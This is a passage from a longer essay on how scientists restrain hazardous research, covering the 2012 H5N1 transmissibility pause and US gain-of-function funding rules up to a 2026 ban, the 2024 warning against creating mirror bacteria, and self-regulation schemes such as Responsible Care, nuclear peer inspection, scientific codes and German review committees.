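In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on any work that could make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. The pause did not cover other H5N1 research, such as tracking the virus in birds. Paul Keim, the advisory board's chairman, called it "an Asilomar moment". The researchers wrote that they needed time to explain the benefits of the research and their precautions, and that governments and other organisations needed time to work out how best to proceed.

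As with the recombinant DNA moratorium, leading researchers called the influenza pause, limited its scope and promised a discussion. But Berg had stopped before completing the experiment that worried people, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done theirs. Their claims to priority were on file at two leading journals, so they lost little by waiting. The pause could prevent further experiments, but it couldn't eliminate the viruses they had already made.

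The two moratoria also differed in their stated purposes. Berg's committee asked whether the experiments were safe. The influenza researchers wrote as if the value of their work was settled and they only had to persuade everyone else. This was a poor way to approach critics such as the microbiologist Richard Ebright, who thought nobody should have done the studies. Ron Atlas, a biologist who attended a debate at the New York Academy of Sciences, told Holtcamp that the debate was as hostile as any meeting he could recall.

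The researchers extended the pause to about a year, several times its original length. In January 2013, 40 of them announced that it was over in countries whose governments had set conditions for the work. Laboratories in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, were to wait until the US government had done the same. It issued criteria for funding H5N1 studies the following month. No breach became public. The researchers who had started the pause decided when it had achieved its aims, and their opponents had no say in that decision.

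### From a funding pause to a ban

The US government had begun to write its own rules during the pause. A March 2012 policy required agencies to look for dangerous projects before funding them, because a finished manuscript is almost impossible to contain. A series of changes followed.

| Year | US measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Review by funding agencies | Screened work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins for seven dangerous effects, and required plans to reduce the risk |
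| 2014 | Review by institutions | Gave universities and other institutions a similar duty |
| 2014–2017 | Funding pause | Stopped new money for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | Review by the health department | Required special review before funding work expected to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen |
| 2024 | Combined policy | Would have merged and widened these reviews from May 2025 |
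| 2025 | Executive order | Suspended or ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |
| 2026 | Government-wide policy | Prohibited federal funding for such research |

The funding pause of October 2014 followed accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at federal laboratories. It was compulsory for researchers who needed new government money, and the government asked those with other funding to stop voluntarily. When the NIH lifted it in December 2017, the agency's director, Francis Collins, said that the pause had initially halted 21 projects and that ten had since received exemptions. In 2019, seven years after the original dispute, *Science* reported that the new review had approved work in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. Both teams could continue much the same line of research under closer supervision.

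President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 stopped the next policy a day before it was due to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already prepared for the policy. They now had to work out how the order affected projects in progress. The NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest until a new policy was ready. In June it gave grant holders 13 days to report any affected work it had not already identified, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

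The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms.

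These are almost the same seven effects that agencies had looked for since 2012. Under the 2012 policy, a project that might have one of these effects needed a plan to reduce the risk, and the list of 15 agents kept the number of such projects small. The 2026 policy has no list, so a project on any biological agent can qualify, and the plan must now ensure that the dangerous work doesn't happen. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such research, welcomes the change, and in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) he reads it as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

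The hardest cases will be projects that might produce one of the outcomes unintentionally. Researchers must judge for themselves whether their project might do so, put the judgment in writing and update it as the work proceeds. If it might, their institution assesses the project and an independent federal body reviews it before the project receives any money. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk. Anyone whose work unexpectedly enters the banned category must stop and report it within 24 hours.

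A researcher who breaks these rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. In the running example, a penalty worth 40 was enough if the chance of discovery was one in four, and five years without federal money would cost most university laboratories much more than that. But an audit won't expose every false statement, and the same penalty can apply to a scientist who honestly failed to recognise the danger. An honest scientist may therefore find it safer not to look closely at what the experiment has produced.

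The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, and such a ban would require a new law. An institution that receives federal life-science money must report its privately funded projects in the dangerous categories every year. Other institutions are only encouraged to supervise such projects, but are warned that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal funding later. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is also still allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

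In late 2026 the new system was still incomplete. The suspension of projects flagged under the 2025 order was supposed to last until the government wrote a policy, but it was still in force four months after the policy was written. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that these projects would remain paused until the agency set its own requirements and the review body was in place. The policy itself gives two deadlines for agencies' guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. The 120-day deadline passed on 17 November, and about a week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still showed no NIH guidance.

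### Why the outcomes differed

In 1974 scientists disagreed about how dangerous recombinant DNA was, but most could accept that nobody knew. Pausing the research to find out was reasonable, and later experience could change people's minds. In the 2012 dispute over influenza research, the two sides had already reached opposite conclusions. Estimates of the chance that the work would cause a pandemic were very far apart, and no one could settle the matter by waiting to see how often it did, so another meeting was unlikely to help much.

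Safety rules also suited recombinant DNA research better than the influenza studies. Most researchers used recombinant DNA to study genes, which they could do with weakened bacteria, and the feared property was a side effect of the method. The influenza researchers wanted to investigate greater transmissibility itself, so a virus that couldn't spread would not have answered their question. Better laboratories could reduce the chance of an escape, but they could not prevent misuse of the published method. Rules about handling the virus also could not satisfy critics who objected to creating it at all.

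Both moratoria probably held because scientists expected to resume the work, and a pause of seven months or even a year sets a laboratory back very little. For the same reason, we can't learn much from either about how to persuade scientists to give something up for good. The people who accepted the pause in 2012 never agreed to a permanent one. When the US government decided that some of this research should stop altogether, it used funding bans and penalties rather than asking scientists to stop voluntarily.

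Control of research funding mattered in both cases. The NIH had no particular stake in the experiments that Berg's committee wanted to defer, and it could turn the Asilomar recommendations into conditions that most American laboratories had to meet. Similar bodies abroad adopted the recommendations too. The NIH had funded both H5N1 studies, however, and its leaders publicly defended them in December 2011. Its funding gave it great power over the researchers, including Fouchier in the Netherlands, but critics had little reason to see it as neutral.

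Atlas and Ebright drew opposite conclusions from the influenza dispute. Ebright told Holtcamp that pathogen researchers, left to themselves, would disregard the public interest, so oversight had to come from outside. Atlas replied in effect that a government can only control research in its own country, so control ultimately had to depend on voluntary action by scientists everywhere. Ebright has the stronger case where the researchers most involved are convinced that the work should continue. But American rules can apply to foreign laboratories only through grants and collaborations, so Atlas's objection grows stronger as other countries pay for more of their own research.

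### What the stoppages cost

The recombinant DNA moratorium itself required little sacrifice. Grace concludes that it slowed promising research and had little benefit unrelated to the danger it was meant to address, with the important exception of better laboratory safety. Berg later considered encouraging physical precautions one of Asilomar's most important results. Scientists from other fields had been moving into molecular biology without much training in handling dangerous organisms, so some of those precautions would have been worth having anyway.

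The guidelines that followed were a greater burden on researchers. In *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), Stephen Hall tells how Walter Gilbert's Harvard team took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, in 1978 because the experiment required the strictest containment. Contamination ruined it. Genentech succeeded that year using chemically made DNA, which the guidelines treated more leniently. The rules changed which team succeeded first but hardly delayed the discovery, and patients were receiving the new insulin by 1982.

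The loss from stopping influenza work is harder to estimate, because supporters and critics disagree about what the work would have produced. Supporters expected it to help them recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines, while critics thought safer experiments could do this as well. If the critics are right, the year's pause delayed the researchers somewhat but did the public almost no harm. Counting halted projects, such as the 21 in 2014, doesn't resolve this disagreement.

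Screening for dangerous work may flag few projects. Holtcamp reports that reviewers who read 3,444 NIH progress summaries from 2009 flagged 2.9 per cent, or about 100, for possible dual use. Another team initially flagged 1.6 per cent of 734 registration documents, about a dozen, as possibly of serious concern, but after a closer look found none that anyone could readily use to harm the public. Ebright argued that supervising such a small share could not stop science, and that an accident without supervision would provoke a harsh reaction against all biomedical research.

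Those figures don't show how much a ban harms the few laboratories it affects, and they come from narrower reviews than the one the United States adopted in 2026. The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) objected that the new policy defines several categories of research so broadly that stopping work in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to spend more on safe facilities and training instead. Scientists had similar worries about the laws on access to dangerous pathogens that followed the anthrax attacks of 2001. Morse's *Pathogen Security* (2015) cites a warning that those laws could hinder work on vaccines and treatments and leave society more vulnerable.

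ASM represents the people who would lose funding, so it has an interest in emphasising the downsides. But the concern about breadth has some support. In July 2025 *Science* reported that the NIH had suspended dozens of pathogen studies under the executive order, including some on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis researchers routinely study drug resistance because resistant strains already infect people, and few of the critics who objected to the H5N1 papers in 2012 had asked anyone to stop that work.

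## Mirror life: researchers who gave up their own goal

The influenza researchers who paused their work in 2012 had already made the viruses that worried their critics. Biologists who had hoped to build mirror life gave up that goal by 2024, when nobody could yet do it. They now argue that no one should make a mirror organism unless new evidence shows it would be safe.

### What mirror life would be

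Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Known life mostly uses one form of each. Its DNA is right-handed, and its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares them to gloves, since a left glove won't fit a right hand.

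In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. On its own, it would work just like the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on. Evolution can't produce one because it changes organisms in small steps and can't reverse all their molecules at once.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, describe two main dangers. The first is infection. Bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or the gut, and the immune system normally clears them. It recognises them largely by the shapes of their molecules, so it might miss a mirror bacterium or respond too weakly. The bacterium might then multiply until it killed its host, whether a person, an animal or a plant, even if it had no special ability to cause disease. The second is that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack a mirror bacterium, so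 it could spread like an invasive species and keep infecting new hosts.

Adamala and colleagues don't think safeguards would be enough. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to depend on nutrients found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might undo that safeguard, and someone else could remove it on purpose. New medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat the whole natural world. They also see little benefit in making the bacterium, since useful mirror molecules can be made in other ways.

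### Doubts about the danger and the date

Much of this argument is extrapolation. In *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (The Straits Times), scientists at the National University of Singapore, who co-hosted a conference on mirror life in September 2026, acknowledge that nobody could confirm some of the worst predictions without creating the organism. Michael Kay, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, said there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience.

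The prediction about immune systems is the most important and among the least certain. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to identify invaders, and that they don't reliably provoke antibodies. But a bacterium contains many other kinds of molecule. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), an article for The Biologist, reports that some researchers point to glycans, sugar structures that help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. Glycans vary in handedness between species, so immune systems may be better at detecting mirror bacteria than the warning suggests. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (KZ24 News, 2026) reports that British scientific advisers have also noted that reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues would answer that a bacterium may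 not need a special means of infection if the body's defences don't respond.

Scientists can investigate part of this question without making a mirror organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has run computer simulations that suggest few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert there, told Ireland that the next step is to check whether immune systems would really fail to detect one. The centre has listed experiments that would not bring mirror life any closer, and is offering grants for them.

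Experts also differ in how worried they are. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes one who was "terrified" and another who took the threat "not at all" seriously, because no one had come close to making mirror life. That suggests the danger is distant, but it doesn't make a mirror bacterium any safer. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, raised the more relevant doubt that nobody knows whether such an organism could survive or compete outside controlled conditions.

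The usual estimate is that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away. RAND, an American research organisation, still gave that range in November 2026 in *A Policymaker’s Guide to Mirror Life*, by Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a wider range of 10 to 50 years and quotes the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, another author of the 2024 paper, who thinks it is "probably quite some ways off". Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* reports that Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image molecules, supports caution but doubts that anyone will make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

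Some recent work suggests that the earlier dates are possible. In July 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, an assembly of non-living components that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It has ordinary handedness and isn't fully alive. According to Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026), George Church, a geneticist and another of the 2024 authors, named two significant advances, SpudCell and one from his own laboratory. Progress in AI might shorten the wait further.

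The doubts make catastrophe less likely than the most alarming headlines suggest. But if a mirror bacterium would bring hardly any benefit that scientists can't get in other ways, even a modest chance of irreversible harm is a good reason not to build it. The doubts matter much more in deciding which useful research to restrict.

### From a research grant to a warning

Scientists have known of the possible danger for decades. Ireland cites a 1992 warning in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and that anyone hoping to make them should consider this before starting. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation nonetheless gave two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale. The grants' stated aim was to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research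 Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Chinese and European public funders supported related projects.

Adamala was among the researchers who wanted to make a mirror cell. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that she had changed course in 2023, after studying the risks in detail. According to Stanford University (2024), David Relman, a microbiologist there, helped organise a group to examine the risks almost two years before it published its conclusions. The group included immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease, as well as people who knew how to build cells. Most of them at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major risk.

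They published their warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. The paper had 38 authors, from countries including China, India, Japan, Brazil and the United States. They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted, and that funders announce that they would not fund it. They also invited other scientists to prove them wrong.

Unlike Leo Szilard in 1939, the mirror-life group chose publicity over secrecy. A public report on whether mirror bacteria are feasible may be an information hazard, because a hostile reader could learn from it that the goal is worth pursuing. But the idea had been in print since 1992, and funders had already paid for work towards it. The group could hardly have persuaded funders to stop without explaining why.

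### Why the pioneers' renunciation carries weight

The warning, like the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, was more believable because some of its authors were giving up their own plans. Adamala and the others who had wanted to build a mirror cell had a reason to play down the danger. They also understood the methods well enough to know that the goal was realistic.

This reasoning applies to only some of the 38 authors. The ecologists, for example, gave up nothing. The pioneers also gave up less than it may seem, because success was so far away. If the discovery in the running example were another twenty years away, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year would reduce the hazardous project's value from 50 to about 28. The safe project is worth 40, so the researcher would do better to drop the hazardous one. The example leaves out the papers a laboratory could publish along the way, but the pioneers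 can still publish most of those, because they gave up mirror organisms and kept their work on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells.

They also gained a publication, because the group explained its reasons in a leading journal. Their decision is therefore less impressive as a sacrifice, but it gives other fields a more useful model. Journals could credit researchers who decide to stop by publishing their careful risk analyses. This wouldn't require a prize, or a jury to guess what the researchers might have done. It would work only where explaining the danger doesn't make it much worse.

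The nature of the danger also made restraint easier. A mirror bacterium that spread around the world would threaten its makers as well as everyone else, so a researcher who believes the warning has selfish reasons to stop and needs to rely less on conscience than one whose work endangers only strangers.

These incentives will change as the technology improves. Once the discovery is less than about seven and a half years away, the hazardous project in the example is again worth more than the safe one. That point comes sooner if rivals have dropped out. The pioneers' decision to give up their goal in 2024 is therefore good evidence that they took the danger seriously, but weak evidence of what an ambitious laboratory would do in 2040.

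### How funders and international bodies responded

After the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement urging that no one create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create it.

Funders can do a lot to enforce such a norm, because the work is expensive. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that it would cost about half a billion dollars over 10 to 30 years. Doing it within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2019 grants covered less than 1 per cent of even the lower figure. A mirror-life project would therefore need major backers, and one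 laboratory could hardly complete it unnoticed.

Several American funders have said they will not fund mirror life. Renaissance Philanthropy, which directs donors' money to science, published its refusal in November 2025. Ireland writes that some funders have gone further and asked the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling mirror life. In October 2025, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The guidance tells applicants to consider the risk but doesn't rule the work out.

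The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum on how to govern it. The strongest measure came in July, when the US government banned funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

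RAND published a strategy the same month. Its aim, according to KZ24 News, was to keep anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. RAND argued that once a viable organism existed, it might be too late for the usual approach of watching the consequences and correcting mistakes. RAND researchers had earlier tested existing oversight against imagined futures, such as one in which political tension drives a state to seek a new biological weapon. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might be enough, but that many of the experts changed their minds when they worked through these scenarios.

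The conference in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026 was meant to share research and develop governance recommendations. Searches found no joint declaration from it. In The Straits Times, the co-hosts support restrictions on work aimed at creating mirror organisms, but report that scientists still disagree about how early in the research those restrictions should begin.

### Whether a moratorium exists

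Ireland reported in February 2026 that there was no sign of a moratorium on mirror-life research, although Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* states that scientists chose to halt it as soon as its dangers became clear. Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium. He thought a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life was "a simple ask".

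Work towards mirror organisms seems to have stopped. Two of the 2024 authors wrote in Think Global Health, an online magazine, that as far as they knew nobody was still pursuing the goal. But the researchers stopped individually, and no scientific body set common terms that a laboratory could break. No government had banned the research by law as of September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

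| Measure | Whom it restrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The pioneers' renunciation | Those who made it | Researchers who disagree or change their minds |
| Funders' refusals | People who need those funders' money | Other backers |
| US funding ban of July 2026 | Federally funded researchers | Work paid for privately or by other governments |
| UNESCO committee's call for a moratorium | Nobody directly | Everything, until governments or funders act on it |

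The pioneers probably know most of the people with the skills to attempt a mirror bacterium, so their report that the work has stopped deserves some trust. It provides little evidence about secret programmes. The halt also doesn't show that restraint would last, because a laboratory that pursued the work now would gain very little. The Think Global Health article likewise argues that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and calls on governments to turn it into policy.

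The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers question the wisdom of calling for a moratorium before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous. It adds that an American moratorium might encourage scientists to move abroad. But a narrow ban would meet less resistance now than in ten years' time, because hardly anyone's career or company yet depends on making a mirror organism.

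### Where to draw the line

Science would lose little from a ban limited to mirror organisms. It is harder to decide what to do about research that has good uses but also makes such an organism easier to build.

Mirror molecules are already useful in medicine. The body's enzymes can't easily break them down and the immune system mostly doesn't react to them, so drugs made from them can last longer and cause fewer unwanted reactions. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. More than twenty approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Researchers also use mirror proteins to work out the structures of ordinary ones, and mirror DNA and RNA in diagnostic probes that resist decay.

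None of these molecules can reproduce or evolve, so an escape would not start an epidemic. Kay, whose laboratory develops mirror drugs, makes this point in an interview with the University of Utah. He has an interest in the matter, and the 2024 paper he co-signed recommends no new restrictions on such work. That exemption reflects a real difference in danger, although critics of the first Asilomar meeting would recognise the pattern of scientists drawing a line just beyond their own research.

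The dispute is mainly about the intermediate steps. Adamala and colleagues propose stopping before anyone makes a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell, so that anyone who attempts a mirror bacterium would still face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. If only the last step were forbidden, legitimate research might complete all the others, and a single reckless group could then finish quickly and cheaply.

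Mirror ribosomes fall between the useful molecules and those proposed limits. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version would make mirror proteins. Supporters say drug manufacturers could use one outside any living cell to simplify production. Fady would rather nobody made one, because it could bring mirror life much closer. He told Ireland that he could accept it if no one ever took the next step of putting it into an organism or a synthetic cell.

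That condition would be hard to keep. The first laboratory to make a mirror ribosome could promise never to misuse it, but its promise wouldn't bind another group that copied the method. But chemists can already make mirror molecules without a ribosome, so a ban would make some drugs more expensive or slower to develop, not impossible. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how much cheaper a mirror ribosome would make those drugs and how much of the remaining difficulty of creating a mirror organism it would remove. The American funding rules don't settle the question, because they name only the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers making a mirror ribosome for drug production could argue that their project neither aims to create such an organism nor has a substantial risk of doing so.

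The Singapore hosts suggest increasing scrutiny in stages instead of relying on a single cutoff. Work on individual molecules would continue freely, while projects that combined several of the capabilities needed to make a mirror cell would face closer review. This would spare most of the useful research. But someone would have to keep track of work in many laboratories, since two projects that are harmless separately might together supply most of those capabilities. Zakaria found that many people consider it too early to intervene. She wants them to say now which developments would change their minds and who is responsible for watching for those developments.

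## Standing rules: codes, review committees and industry screening

Most biologists who have studied mirror life agree that nobody should build a mirror organism, but no one has the job of checking whether anyone does. Self-regulation is meant to fill such gaps. A profession or industry writes rules for its own members and keeps applying them after the original alarm has faded. How well this works depends mostly on who checks for breaches and what happens to offenders.

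### From a norm to a working rule

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Törbel, a Swiss village where only citizens could use the common mountain pasture. A rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send up more cows than he could feed over the winter, and an official who caught someone cheating could fine him and keep half the money.

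Ostrom drew eight design principles from lasting arrangements for managing shared resources. Everyone knows who may use the resource. The rules suit local conditions, and the people who must follow them can help change them. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated breaches. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The state accepts the group's right to organise. Large systems have rules at several levels.

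How harsh penalties must be depends largely on how often breaches are detected. In the running example, the expected penalty must be 10 to close the gap between the hazardous project and the safe one. If neighbours notice nine breaches in ten, as they might with cows, a fine of about 11 is enough. If a committee learns of only one breach in twenty, the penalty must be 200, twice the credit for the discovery.

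A scientific field meets some of Ostrom's conditions better than others:

| Condition | How far a scientific field meets it |
|---|---|
| Clear membership | Poorly: anyone with the skill and equipment can do the work |
| Rules made by the people they bind | Well, though outsiders who bear the risk seldom take part |
| Monitoring | Well after publication, poorly before it |
| Graduated penalties | Employers and funders can impose them, colleagues mostly can't |
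| Cheap settlement of disputes | Poorly, outside formal misconduct procedures |

A small research field, whose members meet every year and read each other's papers, is fairly similar to a village that shares a pasture. But a herder who overgrazes the pasture has less grass the next year, while most victims of a laboratory outbreak would be strangers to the researchers. Light penalties for first offences are also safer for pastures, because one extra cow does little damage. The first serious breach with a dangerous pathogen could cause a disaster, so graduated penalties have to start with earlier lapses, such as skipping a safety review.

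### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no penalties. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched the Responsible Care programme and required all members to join. Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or distrusts.

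The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A firm had to keep reducing its waste but chose by how much, just as AI companies set the terms of their own safety policies. In principle, a firm could comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

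*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems with industry self-regulation. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection). Members may do little after joining because nobody checks (moral hazard). Firms that contribute nothing still benefit when the industry's reputation improves (free riding). *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian report, had also found collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

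King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether the American programme had reduced pollution. Its data came from the government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The 130 to 160 firms that were members of the programme owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than that counted as dirty for its sector.

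Firms that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme didn't help its members improve, but only weak evidence that it held them back. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress that it would probably have made without the programme.

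King and Lenox suggest that membership served as insurance. A company facing a lawsuit or protest could point to the programme, and outsiders found it harder to tell good firms from bad. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were. But later work is consistent with King and Lenox's findings. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. After trying to correct for the kinds of firm that chose to join, they estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

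The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents. A likely reason is that the auditors certified that a firm had a system for managing its risks, and a firm can have such a system without reducing those risks.

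The association, now the American Chemistry Council, says that nearly 1,200 plants undergo such audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen 45 per cent since 2017 and their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen 2 per cent, though the number of plants reporting those pollutants also rose. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of either change is due to the programme.

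### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear operators built a stronger system after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, grades the findings, and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives.

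In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees considers the result a surprising success for self-regulation. His title refers to the operators' shared fate, since one more serious accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country. A White House commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill applied the same reasoning to offshore drilling, concluding that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on "its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*).

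The chemical companies were in a similar position after Bhopal, so shared fate can't explain the difference. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point to the small number of nuclear operators, regulation that limited competition among them, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

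INPO states in NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that every company operating or building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously since 1979. Insurance makes it impractical not to join. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), one mutual insurer, owned by the operators, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities. The insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The operators would share the bill for an accident, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

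Peer pressure alone was sometimes too weak. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC closed the plant in 1987, after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that their recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed that acid was eating through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio until workers found the hole in 2002.

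It is also hard to say how much safety INPO added. Every operator belongs, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The case shows that strong self-regulation is possible alongside a strong regulator. Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the oil-spill commission, said any INPO for oil should come in addition to strong federal regulation.

### Codes of conduct for scientists

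Scientific codes of conduct have much weaker backing than even Responsible Care. In 2015 chemists from 24 countries wrote the Hague Ethical Guidelines with support from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban on such weapons. The guidelines ask chemists to benefit humanity, prevent misuse, teach others about the danger and accept oversight. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and a network of science academies developed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, ten principles for life scientists that include assessing risks before starting research and taking care over what to publish.

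Neither set of guidelines has members, inspectors, penalties or appeals. They are templates for universities, societies and governments to adapt, and they influence dS in the choice inequality only if an employer or funder makes them a condition of a job or grant. Until then, scientists mainly learn from them what colleagues expect. This has some value, because it is hard to object to a colleague's work without a shared idea of what is wrong. But He Jiankui, who edited human embryos in defiance of published principles, knew those principles well and claimed to have followed them.

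### Review committees in Germany

Review committees are one way to apply a code. In 2014 Germany's main research funder, the German Research Foundation, and its National Academy of Sciences recommended that research institutions write rules for security-relevant research and have a special committee advise on them. Two years later they suggested that existing research ethics committees could give this advice instead. The German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and the government, wanted a law that would define such research and make it compulsory to consult a national commission. Several of its members wanted a federal authority with the power to approve or refuse the research.

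Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argues that professional committees are not enough to prevent the misuse of research. German ethics committees usually include a judge, an ethicist and at least three clinicians. They are good at protecting patients in research, but they know little about terrorism or biological warfare and have no established link to the security agencies, which may be unable to share what they know. The members are also researchers with an interest in seeing research go ahead. Finally, professional ethics applies only to members of the profession, and the person who misuses a published method may be an outsider.

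The lack of expertise is the easiest of these problems to fix, because an institution can appoint a security specialist. The conflict of interest is harder to fix, because a university that refuses a project may lose a grant and a researcher to one that allows it, and it gains nothing from the harm it prevents elsewhere. A national commission would have less reason to be lenient. Salloch would keep professional committees for advice and education but add legal oversight for high-risk work. Opponents usually object that laws endanger academic freedom. Salloch agrees that this freedom matters, but argues that it does not always outweigh protection from a catastrophe.

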